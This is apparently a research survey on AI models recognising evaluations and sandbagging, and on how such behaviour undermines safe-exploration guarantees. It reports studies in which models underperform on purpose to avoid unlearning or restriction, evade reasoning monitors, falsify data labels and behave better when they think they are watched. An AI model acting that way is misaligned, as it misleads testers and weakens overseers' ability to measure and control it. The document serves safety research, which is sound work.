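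Figures for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, suggest that reading a model's internals can fail to detect its suspicion of being tested, even when the model states it. According to published notes on its system card, the model showed internal signs of suspicion without expressing it in 6.5 per cent of its turns, expressed it without a matching internal sign in 0.8 per cent, and showed both in 0.3 per cent. The internal method therefore missed nearly three-quarters of the turns in which the model openly raised the possibility of a test.

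### A model with a known label

Judging how good an internal method is requires knowing whether the model took a given prompt for a test. The prompt's origin doesn't settle this, because a model can mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request, or a real user's odd question for a test. The AUROC scores of Nguyen and colleagues and of Heidari and colleagues show how well probes identify where a prompt came from, not whether the model took it for a test.

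In November 2026, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it classifies the prompt as a test. Its reasoning mentions tests much less often than the original model's does. The researchers then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations before it appeared, using methods that had no information about what the sign meant.

| Method | How it reads the activations | Best median AUROC |
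|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Weighted sum at one layer | 0.66 |
| Jacobian Lens | Converts activations into words the model is disposed to produce | 0.72 |
| Activation Oracles | A second model answers questions about the activations | 0.63 |

The medians cover four sets of prompts, and none of the methods was reliable across them. The Jacobian Lens reached 0.82 on real chats, but all three methods performed close to chance on a set designed to trigger evaluation awareness. Each figure is also for the best of many variants, chosen by its results on these same prompts. A tester who had to choose a variant in advance would probably do worse.

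This evidence comes from a single model whose behaviour was trained in, and better methods may be developed. But detection was easier in one respect, because the model relied on conspicuous cues. Test recognition based on subtler signs would presumably be harder to detect.

### What developers report about the newest models

In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real-world settings.

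The company also examined the model's activations. For each transcript from an automated audit, an investigator reviewed them with interpretability tools, and a judge scored the evidence of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more.

| Model | Share scoring 6 or more |
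|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5 | 32% |

A score of 6 on this scale requires evidence that awareness of the test affected the model's behaviour. A model that noticed the test but behaved as before would score lower, so the true rate of recognition may be above 43 per cent. The method also relies on reading activations, which Donnelly and colleagues found to be uncertain. As cheema complains, the system card's wording leaves it unclear how common recognition was overall.

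Earlier in the year, Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than previous models, and that its internal representations appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use. So the decline in mentions between Opus 4.5 and 4.6 was not the start of a steady trend, although models' ability to recognise tests has mostly grown.

OpenAI's recent models show a similar increase. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, mentioned tests in its reasoning much more than GPT-5.6 Sol did, even though it relied less on written reasoning. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed still more signs of evaluation awareness, according to the OpenAI system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In some tests it was also better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning, so a count of its statements about tests is less reliable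 than the same count for its predecessors.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should weigh this result alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. For Google's models, Li and colleagues found an increase from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a predecessor of Gemini 4.

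Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned tests so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

### Recognising a test or recognising a format

Many benchmark questions are multiple choice or follow a fixed template, whereas real users write loosely. A probe or a model could therefore tell the two apart by layout alone, without using the idea of a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) treats this as a central concern for the field. The main comparison by Heidari and colleagues is open to this objection because it sets real chats against benchmark questions.

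Devbunova examined this directly on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. She had another model rewrite real users' requests as benchmark questions, and she used dialogue from a conversational benchmark as tests that don't look like tests. She trained one probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, and another on all four kinds of prompt.

| Kind of prompt | Classified as a test by the usual probe | Classified as a test by the probe trained on all four |
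|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in conversational form | 0% | 100% |
| Real requests in conversational form | 0% | 0% |
| Real requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned only the layout. It still classified real requests as real when they were reworded to sound academic but kept their structure. The second probe did much better, and Devbunova takes this as a sign that the model represents the context separately from the format. That conclusion may be too strong, because the second probe was trained on examples from all four sources and could have learned to recognise the sources. Neither probe classified any prompt from two well-known collections of harmful requests as a test, although researchers use both collections for safety testing.

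There is better evidence that models connect these signals with the idea of a test. When Heidari and colleagues shifted the activations of three models towards the "test" end of the probe's scale, the models mentioned tests more often. The model that Donnelly and colleagues built also responds to plain statements about whether it is being tested. When told nothing about this, it put its sign on 99.7 per cent of its answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. When the instructions said that this was not an evaluation, the figure dropped to 0.1 per cent, although the format of the questions had not changed.

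The same model also relied heavily on format when it wasn't told that it was being evaluated. It used the sign in only 5 per cent of its answers to HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that don't look like exam questions. After it learned that it was in an evaluation, the figure was 94.3 per cent. Before the extra training, the model sometimes remarked on the purpose of such requests, so other models may rely more on a request's apparent purpose.

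The objection therefore weakens many of the probe results, but it doesn't show that models lack the concept of a test. Multiple-choice layout also cannot explain why Needham and colleagues found that models recognised tests best when the tasks were agentic. Those tasks contain other clues that they are tests, though, such as a tool for submitting the final answer.

A model that reacts only to a test's format is still a problem for the tester. If it performs worse whenever it sees a submission tool, the margin it shows will differ from the true one, regardless of what it understands about tests. But the tester can look for such cues and remove them.

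### Partial recognition during exploration

Opus 4.6 scored an AUROC of 0.89, which still leaves a lot of room for mistakes. Suppose that a model's ratings of tests and of real conversations follow bell curves of the same width. With a threshold at which it mistakes one real conversation in ten for a test, the model would recognise about two tests in three, but if the threshold were raised to allow only one such mistake in a hundred, it would recognise little more than a quarter of the tests.

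In the earlier example, the true margin was 6 − x and the model added 3 to it in every test. Suppose it now does so only when it recognises the test, which happens at random two times in three. The average shown margin is then 8 − x. This is only 2 above the true margin, down from 3, but exploration still goes past the real threshold of 6, and now the tests themselves can cause harm. At condition 7, the average shown margin is 1, but in one test out of three the model behaves as it would in real use, with a margin of −1. The result is an accident, which SafeOpt treats as a noisy reading at a safe point.

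Whether a model recognises a test may depend much more on the test than on chance. Donnelly and colleagues found that their model's use of the sign stayed much the same when they reran a prompt. A tester who repeats one recognisable test may therefore get the same false answer every time, and would have to try differently built tests of the same condition to find that the answers disagree. If recognition were random, repeated tests at condition 5 would show a margin of 4 on some occasions and 1 on others, and the tester could stop there without having harmed anyone.

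Differences between tests can also distort the apparent slope of the margin. If the model rarely recognises the tests needed at low values of x but nearly always recognises those needed at higher values, the gap between the shown and true margins grows with x. The shown margin then falls more slowly than the true one, so the system appears to approach danger more gradually than it does.

Testers would like to discard the results from tests the model recognised, but they can't reliably tell which ones those are. According to the institute's figures for Opus 4.6, discarding every interaction in which the model mentioned a test would remove at most about one in twenty of the interactions it could identify as tests when asked.

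## Whether AI models underperform on purpose

Recognising a test makes the result inaccurate only if the model then behaves differently. Researchers have often got models to underperform on purpose, but usually by giving them a reason to. In some experiments they train or instruct the model to fail, and in others they only tell it that a high score will have bad consequences. There is much less evidence about models given no such training, instruction or warning, which are the models testers mostly deal with.

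### Underperformance on instruction

In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues instructed models to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might reveal dangerous information. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models then failed questions they readily answered under ordinary instructions.

Newer models can also sandbag, or underperform on purpose. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to sandbag on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Both did, and accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. On a set of 50 programming tasks, however, Sol showed no sandbagging even when told to.

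*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked models to hit chosen scores on MMLU. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more easily led to sandbag, so the problem may grow as models improve.

*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, April 2026) examined how small models underperform when told to. Three models each answered 2,000 ten-option questions. Only Llama 3 8B clearly complied, and its accuracy fell from 38.0 to 21.7 per cent. The other two lost 1.3 and 2.5 percentage points.

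Llama mostly favoured certain positions in the list, choosing the fifth option about half the time, rather than working out the right answers and avoiding them. When Cacioli rotated the options so that every position held different content, the overall preference hardly changed. Llama scored 72.1 per cent when the right answer was in fifth place, far above its honest average, and 4.3 per cent when it was in first place. The pattern is clear in the totals but weaker for individual questions, since Llama gave the same letter before and after the rotation only 37.3 per cent of the time. Cacioli expects that more capable models could avoid correct answers selectively, which would not show up as a preference for certain positions.

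Some researchers train models to underperform. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password, and accepted a model only if the password raised its score on some task by at least 10 percentage points. The paper calls such a model an imperfect proxy for one that underperforms on purpose, because it doesn't need to reason about what it would gain by failing.

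### Underperformance to avoid consequences

Summerfield and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. The model did worse than without this warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

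Apollo Research has seen similar behaviour in later models. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. The goals in its instructions strongly influenced how deceptively it behaved. *Scheming research*, an overview of Apollo's work, also lists evidence of sandbagging in an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only low rates in GPT-5.4, released in March 2026.

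*Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness* (Chaudhary, 2026), from the same month, examined how much the wording of the threat matters. Models found their questions in a file next to a document about the consequences of the test. One version of the document said that low scores would trigger unlearning, which is training that removes an ability, and a second said that high scores would. For a third version, another AI model repeatedly rewrote the threat to find the wording that lowered scores the most.

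The plain threat had almost no effect, and no score fell by more than 4.4 points across three models and four kinds of task. The rewritten threat had a large effect on most tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first when the document encouraged high scores and then with the rewritten threat.

| Task | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.8 → 26.5 | 97.8 → 4.0 | 98.2 → 8.3 |
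| School maths problems | 94.7 → 17.5 | 93.2 → 39.8 | 96.0 → 23.2 |
| Knowledge questions | 80.3 → 57.3 | 81.8 → 68.2 | 73.5 → 33.3 |
| Programming | 87.2 → 86.6 | 82.9 → 54.9 | 86.6 → 0.0 |

Under the threat, Claude's programming performance held up, GPT-4o mini's held up partly and Llama's did not hold up at all. This is partly because models sometimes plan to fail but don't manage it. On 78 per cent of the knowledge questions that GPT-4o mini had answered correctly without the threat, its reasoning showed an intention to sandbag but it still gave the correct answer. This was rare in arithmetic, presumably because a model that knows the right option can fail by choosing any other.

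These models date from 2024, and no ordinary test would contain a threat that another AI had refined to make it more effective. The study therefore shows how large the error can become under pressure, but gives little evidence of how often it occurs.

In October, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) asked in *Propensities Please* whether it matters that the model believes the threat. They prompted Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, to pursue a goal and conceal it. The model then answered ordinary data-analysis questions. In one condition, each question came with a note saying that the task stood in for a test of dangerous capabilities and that a high score would count as a sign that the model could sabotage research.

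With the note, Kimi sandbagged on 43 per cent of the questions. The researchers then trained it on invented documents that made the note more credible, and the figure rose to 96 per cent. Without the note, it never sandbagged before or after this training.

The training seems to have worked because it removed almost all of Kimi's doubt about the note. Before the training, the model's reasoning showed doubt in half of its runs, and in those it nearly always answered honestly. When it accepted the note, it sandbagged about 95 per cent of the time.

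A model that thinks a test is artificial and that nothing depends on the score has no reason to hold back, so it can be more honest than a less suspicious model. Kimi sandbagged because it believed the test had consequences, which is different from recognising that it was being tested.

### Whether obeying an instruction counts

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think researchers have read too much into experiments of this kind. They compare the field to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language, when enthusiastic researchers mistook the apes' responses to unconscious prompting for language.

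One objection to the study by van der Weij and colleagues is that the models may have underperformed only because they tend to follow instructions. Failing on request shows that a model can underperform, but not that it would do so without being told to.

A similar problem arises when a model has one goal and then learns something that conflicts with it. Summerfield and colleagues suggest replacing the alarming scenario with a harmless one. A model told to recommend one dessert and then told that another was better might waver between the two, and nobody would call that a threat. They do not rule out scheming, but they want experiments with control conditions that distinguish strategy from obedience.

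In *Ablations for "Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming"*, Apollo reports follow-up tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had underperformed even when nobody gave it a goal. The model also underperformed outside mathematics, on questions about physics, biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

Apollo then changed the consequences of a high score. One critic, Quintin Pope, had suggested that the model was failing to please its developers, because it thought they wanted it to fail. If so, it should also have failed when told that a high score would make them very sad, but it did not. It still sandbagged when the unlearning would make it more helpful to users, so a wish to be helpful doesn't explain the behaviour either. Apollo's closest description was that the model acted as if it aimed to be deployed with its capabilities intact.

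This is good evidence against simple obedience, though only for one model. Claude still learned from the scenario what would happen to it, and a model continuing a familiar kind of story about AI could give the same pattern of answers. The result also doesn't carry over to every model of that generation, since Claude 3.5 Haiku's scores barely changed under the plain threat in Chaudhary's study.

In another reply, Chaudhary concludes that the models were choosing to fail. In 2,402 of 2,419 wrong answers, the model's reasoning contained signs of sandbagging, and replacing it with the reasoning from an honest run restored the right answer. But honest reasoning already contains the solution, so it would restore the right answer whatever had led the model to fail. The replacement shows that the written plan produced the error, but not why the model made the plan.

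The trigger for underperformance matters more to a tester than the model's motive. A falsely low score is just as misleading when the model was instructed to underperform as when it did so strategically, and a developer who wanted to get past a regulator could give that instruction. But a tester who controls the prompt and knows the model's training can rule out instructions. It is harder to rule out a belief about the consequences of scoring high, because the model could acquire it from training data, which may well include public documents about what developers do with models that score too high.

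### Underperformance without prompting

There are few clear cases of models sandbagging without being induced to. Haroen and colleagues first looked for models that spontaneously hide misbehaviour when they think they are being watched. They put 13 open-weight reasoning models in situations that threatened the model or its developer and offered misconduct as a way out. None showed this pattern. Most either declined on the grounds that the misconduct was dishonest or misbehaved despite recognising the test. However, this search was for concealed misconduct rather than hidden abilities.

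An older paper, *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, comes closest to showing a model underperforming on purpose. It reports that Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters, underperformed in one setting without being instructed to. Adding random noise to the model restored its full performance. The model must therefore have had the ability, but the result doesn't establish that it underperformed on purpose.

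Developers' own checks have mostly found no deliberate underperformance. Anthropic says that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging. According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute found no case in which GPT-6 Astra sabotaged AI safety research without being asked to.

Related misbehaviour does occur. When Apollo gave OpenAI's models a simulated research task about the welfare of AI systems, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and its successor, Astra, did so in 17 of 10,000. The rates differ 200-fold, so a rate measured on one model is a poor guide to the next. Apollo doubts that Astra's low rate means much, because the testing period was short and the model often said it was being evaluated (in 50.6 per cent of samples at the highest reasoning setting).

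These negative results are good evidence against frequent, clumsy sandbagging but weak evidence against careful sandbagging, because a model that sandbags well looks exactly like one that lacks the ability. OpenAI writes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

### How awareness changes safety behaviour

Other studies measure what models tend to do rather than what they can do. A model that recognises this kind of test could make itself look safer by refusing harmful requests more often, without failing at any task.

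Heidari and colleagues call the evidence mixed. They report that Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that models that mention being tested also behave more safely. In Kimi K2.5, such remarks caused more refusals on FORTRESS, a safety benchmark. Heidari and colleagues also describe a 2026 study in which models scored safer after training on documents about how evaluations are designed, even though the models never mentioned being tested.

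In 2025, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested a training method against scheming. The method greatly reduced covert misbehaviour. But Apollo Research says the results are harder to interpret because the models also became better at recognising the tests, so part of the improvement could come from models behaving better when they know they are being observed.

More direct evidence comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic suppressed internal features of the model associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more.

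By contrast, according to Heidari and colleagues' summary, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found that remarks about testing had a limited effect on behaviour in the open-weight models they studied. They compared answers with and without such remarks, and also wrote the remarks into the models' reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites another mostly negative result, from Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), who found a compliance gap of more than 1 per cent in only five of 25 models.

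OpenAI's replay of 54,218 real programming tasks also suggests a small effect. Astra received 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was about 57 per cent when OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model mentioned an evaluation, so Astra's advantage did not come from cases in which it said it was being tested.

However, the small effects concern what models say about tests. If a model has already recognised a test without saying so, adding a remark about it to the reasoning may change nothing. Removing the cases with remarks also leaves in those where the model recognised the test silently. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment avoids this problem by suppressing features inside the model, although those features may do more than signal a test.

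The two groups of results may also conflict less than they seem to, because models that recognise a test can interpret it differently. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates remarks that the user is testing the model's abilities from remarks that the user is testing its limits. On FORTRESS, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the test was about ability. An average over both kinds of remark could hide two large effects that partly cancel.

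Recognising a test can make a model look worse as well as better. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that some models comply more readily with harmful requests when nothing real seems to be at stake.

### What the error probably looks like

Whether a safety guarantee still holds when a model sandbags depends on the kind of error the sandbagging causes. In tests of ability, sandbagging always leads the tester to underestimate what the model can do. In tests of how a model tends to behave, the studies also lean towards underestimates, but sandbagging can cause overestimates too.

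The size of the error is mostly unknown. Instructions lowered the scores of OpenAI's models by 16 points on WMDP, and the rewritten threat lowered GPT-4o mini's arithmetic score by 94 points. Another model might lose more points in another test, and there is no estimate for models that nobody has prompted. LoSBO needs a hard limit on measurement errors. Scores lie between 0 and 100, so the tester could set that limit at 100 points, but a rule that subtracts 100 points from every measured margin would never certify anything new.

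Once triggered, sandbagging can affect a large share of a model's answers. On WMDP the models lost nearly a fifth of their correct answers, and Kimi sandbagged on almost every question once it believed the note. Safe exploration usually measures a model by its score on a whole test, and losing even a fifth of the correct answers is enough to make that score false. The number of false scores therefore depends mainly on how many tests contain the trigger, which could be none of them or every test above a certain level of danger.

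Recognising a test does not seem to be enough to make a model underperform. Kimi never sandbagged without the note, and a plain threat had no effect on Chaudhary's models. In the clearest cases without direct instructions to underperform, the model expected a high score to have bad consequences for it. If that holds more widely, underperformance will tend to appear near the danger threshold, because high scores there lead developers to restrict a model. No study has yet tested this by raising the danger step by step.

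Even a small error of this kind can do harm. In the earlier example, the true margin was 6 − x and the tester assumed a Lipschitz constant of 2. Suppose the model answers honestly at conditions 1 and 3.5, which lets the tester certify everything up to 4.75. At 4.75 the true margin is 1.25, but the model shows a margin of 3. The tester then certifies everything up to 6.25, which is past the threshold of 6. All three readings are compatible with the assumed constant.

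It is also unclear whether the error stays the same during a run. The experiments mostly compare scores on separate questions under fixed conditions, so they don't show whether a model that has taken ten tests would respond to the eleventh as it did to the first.

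## Guarantees for functions that drift and for measurements that are sometimes false

SafeOpt's theorem assumes that the function stays fixed and that every reading is accurate apart from random noise. Researchers have relaxed these assumptions one at a time, either letting the function drift while the tester measures it or letting an opponent falsify some of the readings. In both cases safety depends on a limit on the drift or falsification, which the tester usually has to supply in advance.

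### A safe set that can shrink

Developers may update a model while others are still testing it, so a condition that was safe may later become dangerous. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) adapts SafeOpt to functions that drift. Its algorithm, TVSafeOpt, adds time as an input to the Gaussian process. The kernel sets how strongly margins are correlated across time as well as across conditions, so an old reading counts for less than a recent one.

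The tester also supplies L(t), an upper limit on how much the margin at any condition can change between step t and the next. TVSafeOpt uses this limit in two places. Before it carries a confidence interval over to the next step, it widens the interval by this amount at both ends. It also certifies a point at a distance d from a safe point x only if

l(x) − L·d − L(t) ≥ 0.

The last term allows for a further fall in the margin.

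Suppose L(t) is always 0.1 and a test has established a margin of at least 2 at some condition. Ten steps later, without new readings nearby, the tester knows only that the margin is at least 1. After twenty steps, the condition drops out of the safe set. SafeOpt never removes a point in this way. TVSafeOpt stops if its safe set becomes empty, which can happen either because nothing is safe any more or because the lower bounds have fallen too far to certify anything.

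The safety theorem has the same form as SafeOpt's. If the norm bound, the Lipschitz constant, the limits L(t) and the seed are correct, then with probability at least 1 − δ every point in the safe set is safe at every step. The guarantee of finding a good option is weaker, because it applies only after the function has stopped changing.

Li and colleagues tried TVSafeOpt on an artificial problem in which the safe region moves back and forth, so that the starting point itself is sometimes unsafe. SafeOpt kept treating the starting point as safe, while TVSafeOpt allowed for the possibility that it was not. In a case study of three gas compressors, TVSafeOpt's safe sets still contained some unsafe settings, though 73.9 per cent fewer than SafeOpt's, and they covered 40 per cent less of the truly safe region. Li and colleagues also give a version without Lipschitz constants, as Berkenkamp and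 colleagues did for SafeOpt.

### A switch from test to real use

A model that behaves differently in tests could be treated as a drifting target whose margin at condition x jumps from g(x) to s(x) when the model moves from testing into use. L(t) must then be at least as large as the gap between the two at every step where a switch could occur. If the tester cannot rule out a switch at any step, L(t) must be that large at every step.

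In the worked example, the true margin is 6 − x, the model shows 9 − x and the assumed Lipschitz constant is 2. Suppose the tester sets L(t) to 3 and always works from the latest reading. The test at condition 1 shows 8. Subtracting 3 leaves 5, which certifies everything up to 3.5. The test at 3.5 shows 5.5, which leaves 2.5 and certifies everything up to 4.75. An honest model would give the same sequence, which approaches 6 without passing it. But the tester avoids the accident only by knowing the size of the gap between the shown and true margins. With an L(t) of 0.1, which might suit slow drift, exploration would approach 8.9, where the true margin is −2.9.

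A large L(t) also makes old readings useless. If the value could fall by 3 at every step, a reading of 8 would not guarantee a positive margin three steps later. A large L(t) also weakens the theorem about finding a good option, because the theorem subtracts an upper bound on the sum of all the L(t) from every margin. After three steps that sum is 9, which is more than any margin in the example, so the theorem guarantees nothing better than the seed.

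The norm bound causes a similar problem because it limits how abruptly the function can change. In their artificial problem, Li and colleagues gave the safety function's kernel a length scale of 15 time steps. With that kernel, a function of norm B can change by at most about B/15 from one step to the next. A jump of 3 therefore requires a norm of at least 45. Since B is part of the multiplier β, the confidence interval would extend more than 45 standard deviations in each direction.

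Letting L(t) vary from step to step helps with ordinary drift. A developer who updates a model on known dates can set L(t) high on those dates and to zero in between. The tester could treat the model's release the same way, keeping L(t) low during testing and raising it on release day to the size of the gap. That would allow efficient exploration, but the tester would still need to know how large the gap could be.

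### Restarting after a detected change

One can also watch for change instead of limiting it in advance. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe, 2023) does this for small drones, whose behaviour can change through wear or a new task. Its algorithm runs SafeOpt and compares every reading with the Gaussian process's prediction. If the two differ by more than a threshold, the algorithm discards its data, returns to a backup controller and starts exploring again. In simulations and on a real drone, it stayed safe through changes that made ordinary SafeOpt fail.

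The safety proof makes three strong assumptions. The backup controller must be safe whatever has changed, the algorithm must detect every change that matters, and the controller in use when the change happens must not cause a failure before the algorithm reacts. Holzapfel and colleagues acknowledge this and call the search for advance safety guarantees under arbitrary changes an ill-posed problem. Li and colleagues object that the trigger may not fire reliably.

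A rough calculation supports the objection. The threshold is the sum of a term for noise and a term that grows with σ(x), the model's uncertainty at the tested point. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the tester accepts a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm over the whole run. With a common choice for the remaining constants, the threshold ten steps after a restart is about 2 plus four times σ(x). At a condition that the tester has measured only once, σ(x) is about 0.5, so the threshold is about 4 and a drop of 3 would usually go unnoticed.

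If a model holds back consistently in tests, a more sensitive trigger would not help during testing, because the readings never change. If monitoring continues after release, the trigger can detect the switch, but only from a reading in real use. At condition 7 in the example, the prediction is 2 and the first real reading is −1, so the accident has already happened. AI developers have a plausible backup, which is to move the model back into a closed environment without tools. This is enough only if they can recover from whatever the model did first.

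### Variation that grows with the number of rounds

A tester needs to learn as well as stay safe, and one who never leaves the seed learns nothing. Researchers have used bandit problems to study how much anyone can learn about a changing function. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the result of each choice. The variation budget V limits the function's total change over the run, which is calculated by taking the largest change at any input from each round to the next and adding these changes up. Regret here compares the learner with the best choice in each round, not with the best fixed choice.

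*An Optimization-based Algorithm for Non-stationary Kernel Bandits without Prior Knowledge* (Hong, Li and Tewari, 2022) gives an algorithm that restarts when it detects a change and doesn't need V as an input. For very smooth functions, its regret over T rounds grows roughly as V^(1/3)·T^(2/3). *Near-Optimal Algorithm for Non-Stationary Kernelized Bandits* (Iwazaki and Takeno, 2024) proves that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. *Lower Bounds for Time-Varying Kernelized Bandits* (Cai and Scarlett, 2025) independently proves similar limits.

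The idea behind the limit is to divide the run into blocks of H rounds and give each block a new function that is hard to learn, so the learner has to start again each time.

- Learning a hard function costs a regret of about √H per block. There are T/H blocks, so the total regret is about T/√H.
- The hard functions differ from one another by only about 1/√H, so the total variation is about T/H^(3/2).
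- Setting this variation equal to V gives H = (T/V)^(2/3), and the regret becomes V^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

If V stays the same as the run gets longer, the average regret per round falls as T^(−1/3), so making the run a thousand times as long cuts it to a tenth. But if V is a fixed fraction v of T, the regret is v^(1/3)·T, which grows linearly with T. The blocks then have a fixed length, so each function changes before the learner can learn it. Cai and Scarlett state this linear result for the Matérn kernels, a family whose smoothness the user can adjust. Iwazaki and Takeno's bound for the same family implies it too, although their bound for the smoother squared exponential kernel covers only variation that grows more slowly than T.

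The result is the same if we count the changes instead of measuring their size. According to Cai and Scarlett, if a function can change N times, any learner has regret of at least order √(N·T), which is again linear in T if N grows in proportion to T. If a model switches between test behaviour and real behaviour once every ten rounds, with a gap of 3, its total variation is 0.3·T and both results apply.

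These worst-case regret results do not contradict TVSafeOpt's safety theorem, which still holds if L(t) is 3 at every step. A tester can remain safe while the target keeps changing, but may never learn to choose well.

These proofs fix all the functions before the learner's first choice. A target that reacts to the tester could follow a fixed schedule, so the lower limits also apply to it. The guarantee for Hong and colleagues' algorithm does not carry over, because it was proved only for fixed schedules and a reacting target may not follow one.

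A variation budget can also miss false measurements entirely. If a model adds 3 to its margin in every test, the variation from one test to the next is zero, even though every reading is 3 too high.

### A budget for false readings

The other approach keeps the true function fixed and limits the falsification. *Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett, 2020) assumes that each reading is the true value plus random noise plus a corruption chosen by an opponent who knows the true function and everything that has happened so far. The largest corruption that the opponent prepares for any input in each round, summed over all rounds, may not exceed the corruption budget C.

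They illustrate the danger with GP-UCB, a standard optimisation algorithm that always measures where the optimistic bound u(x) is highest. Their example function has a high peak and a lower one. The opponent reduces the readings near the high peak by a third of the peak's height until it has used up a budget of 3.5. By then GP-UCB ranks the high peak below the lower one. It stops measuring there, so it never receives the unaltered readings that would correct the mistake. It spends the rest of the 50 rounds around the lower peak and incurs a loss in each of them.

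In safe exploration, the dangerous corruption is in the opposite direction, making a safety margin look larger than it is. The harm can also come sooner, because a tester who certifies one dangerous condition as safe may cause an accident in the next test, whereas GP-UCB loses a little in each round.

### Widening the intervals

The repair is to make the confidence intervals wide enough to contain the true function even if the opponent has spent its whole budget. To find the necessary width, let c be the list of corruptions so far, c₁, c₂ and so on. The Gaussian process's mean is a weighted sum of the readings, so the corruptions shift it by

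k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹c.

The symbols are those of the variance formula given earlier. Bogunovic and colleagues limit this shift in three steps.

1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the shift is at most σ(x)/√λ multiplied by the square root of cᵀK(K + λI)⁻¹c.
2. The matrix K(K + λI)⁻¹ has no eigenvalue above 1, so that square root is at most the length of c, which is √(c₁² + c₂² + …).
3. The length of a list of numbers is never more than the sum of their sizes, which here is at most C.

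The shift is therefore at most (C/√λ)·σ(x), and the interval remains valid if the multiplier β becomes β + C/√λ.

Bogunovic and colleagues used the wider intervals to limit regret, but it is a short step from there to a safe set. Let μ(x) now be the mean computed from the readings as they are, false ones included, and define the pessimistic bound as

l(x) = μ(x) − (β + C/√λ)·σ(x).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true margin is at least l(x) at every condition in every round, whatever the opponent does within its budget. SafeOpt's safety proof requires only such a bound, a correct Lipschitz constant and a safe seed, so a version of SafeOpt that uses this bound tests and certifies only safe points. If C covers the gaps in all the tests, this guarantee holds for the true margin s as well as the shown margin g.

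A small corruption budget need not limit exploration much. In the earlier example of a model that holds back only near the threshold, one reading was 1.75 too high and the others were accurate, so the total corruption was 1.75. Without noise, a tester who knew this limit could subtract 1.75 from every reading. Exploration would then approach 4.25 and never cross the threshold at 6.

Repeating tests would improve on this. Suppose the tester runs every test ten times and uses the lowest reading. The opponent can raise the lowest reading only by falsifying all ten, so a budget of 1.75 can raise it by at most 0.175. Exploration then approaches 5.825. Repetition works against an opponent of this kind because a fixed budget has to be spread over more readings.

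### Repeating a test that always gives a false answer

The advantage of repetition disappears if every answer is false. Take a single condition that the tester measures n times, and suppose that each reading is 3 too high. Let the Gaussian process start with a variance of 1 at that condition, and let λ be 1. The total corruption is then 3n, and after n readings the standard deviation is 1/√(n + 1). The formula adds

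3n/√(n + 1)

to each side of the interval. This grows roughly as three times the square root of n, so more tests make the certificate weaker.

The false readings themselves do much less damage. They shift the mean by 3n/(n + 1), which is always below 3.

| Tests of the same condition | Actual shift of the mean | Width added using C | Width added using the length of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
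| 10 | 2.73 | 9.05 | 2.86 |
| 100 | 2.97 | 29.85 | 2.99 |

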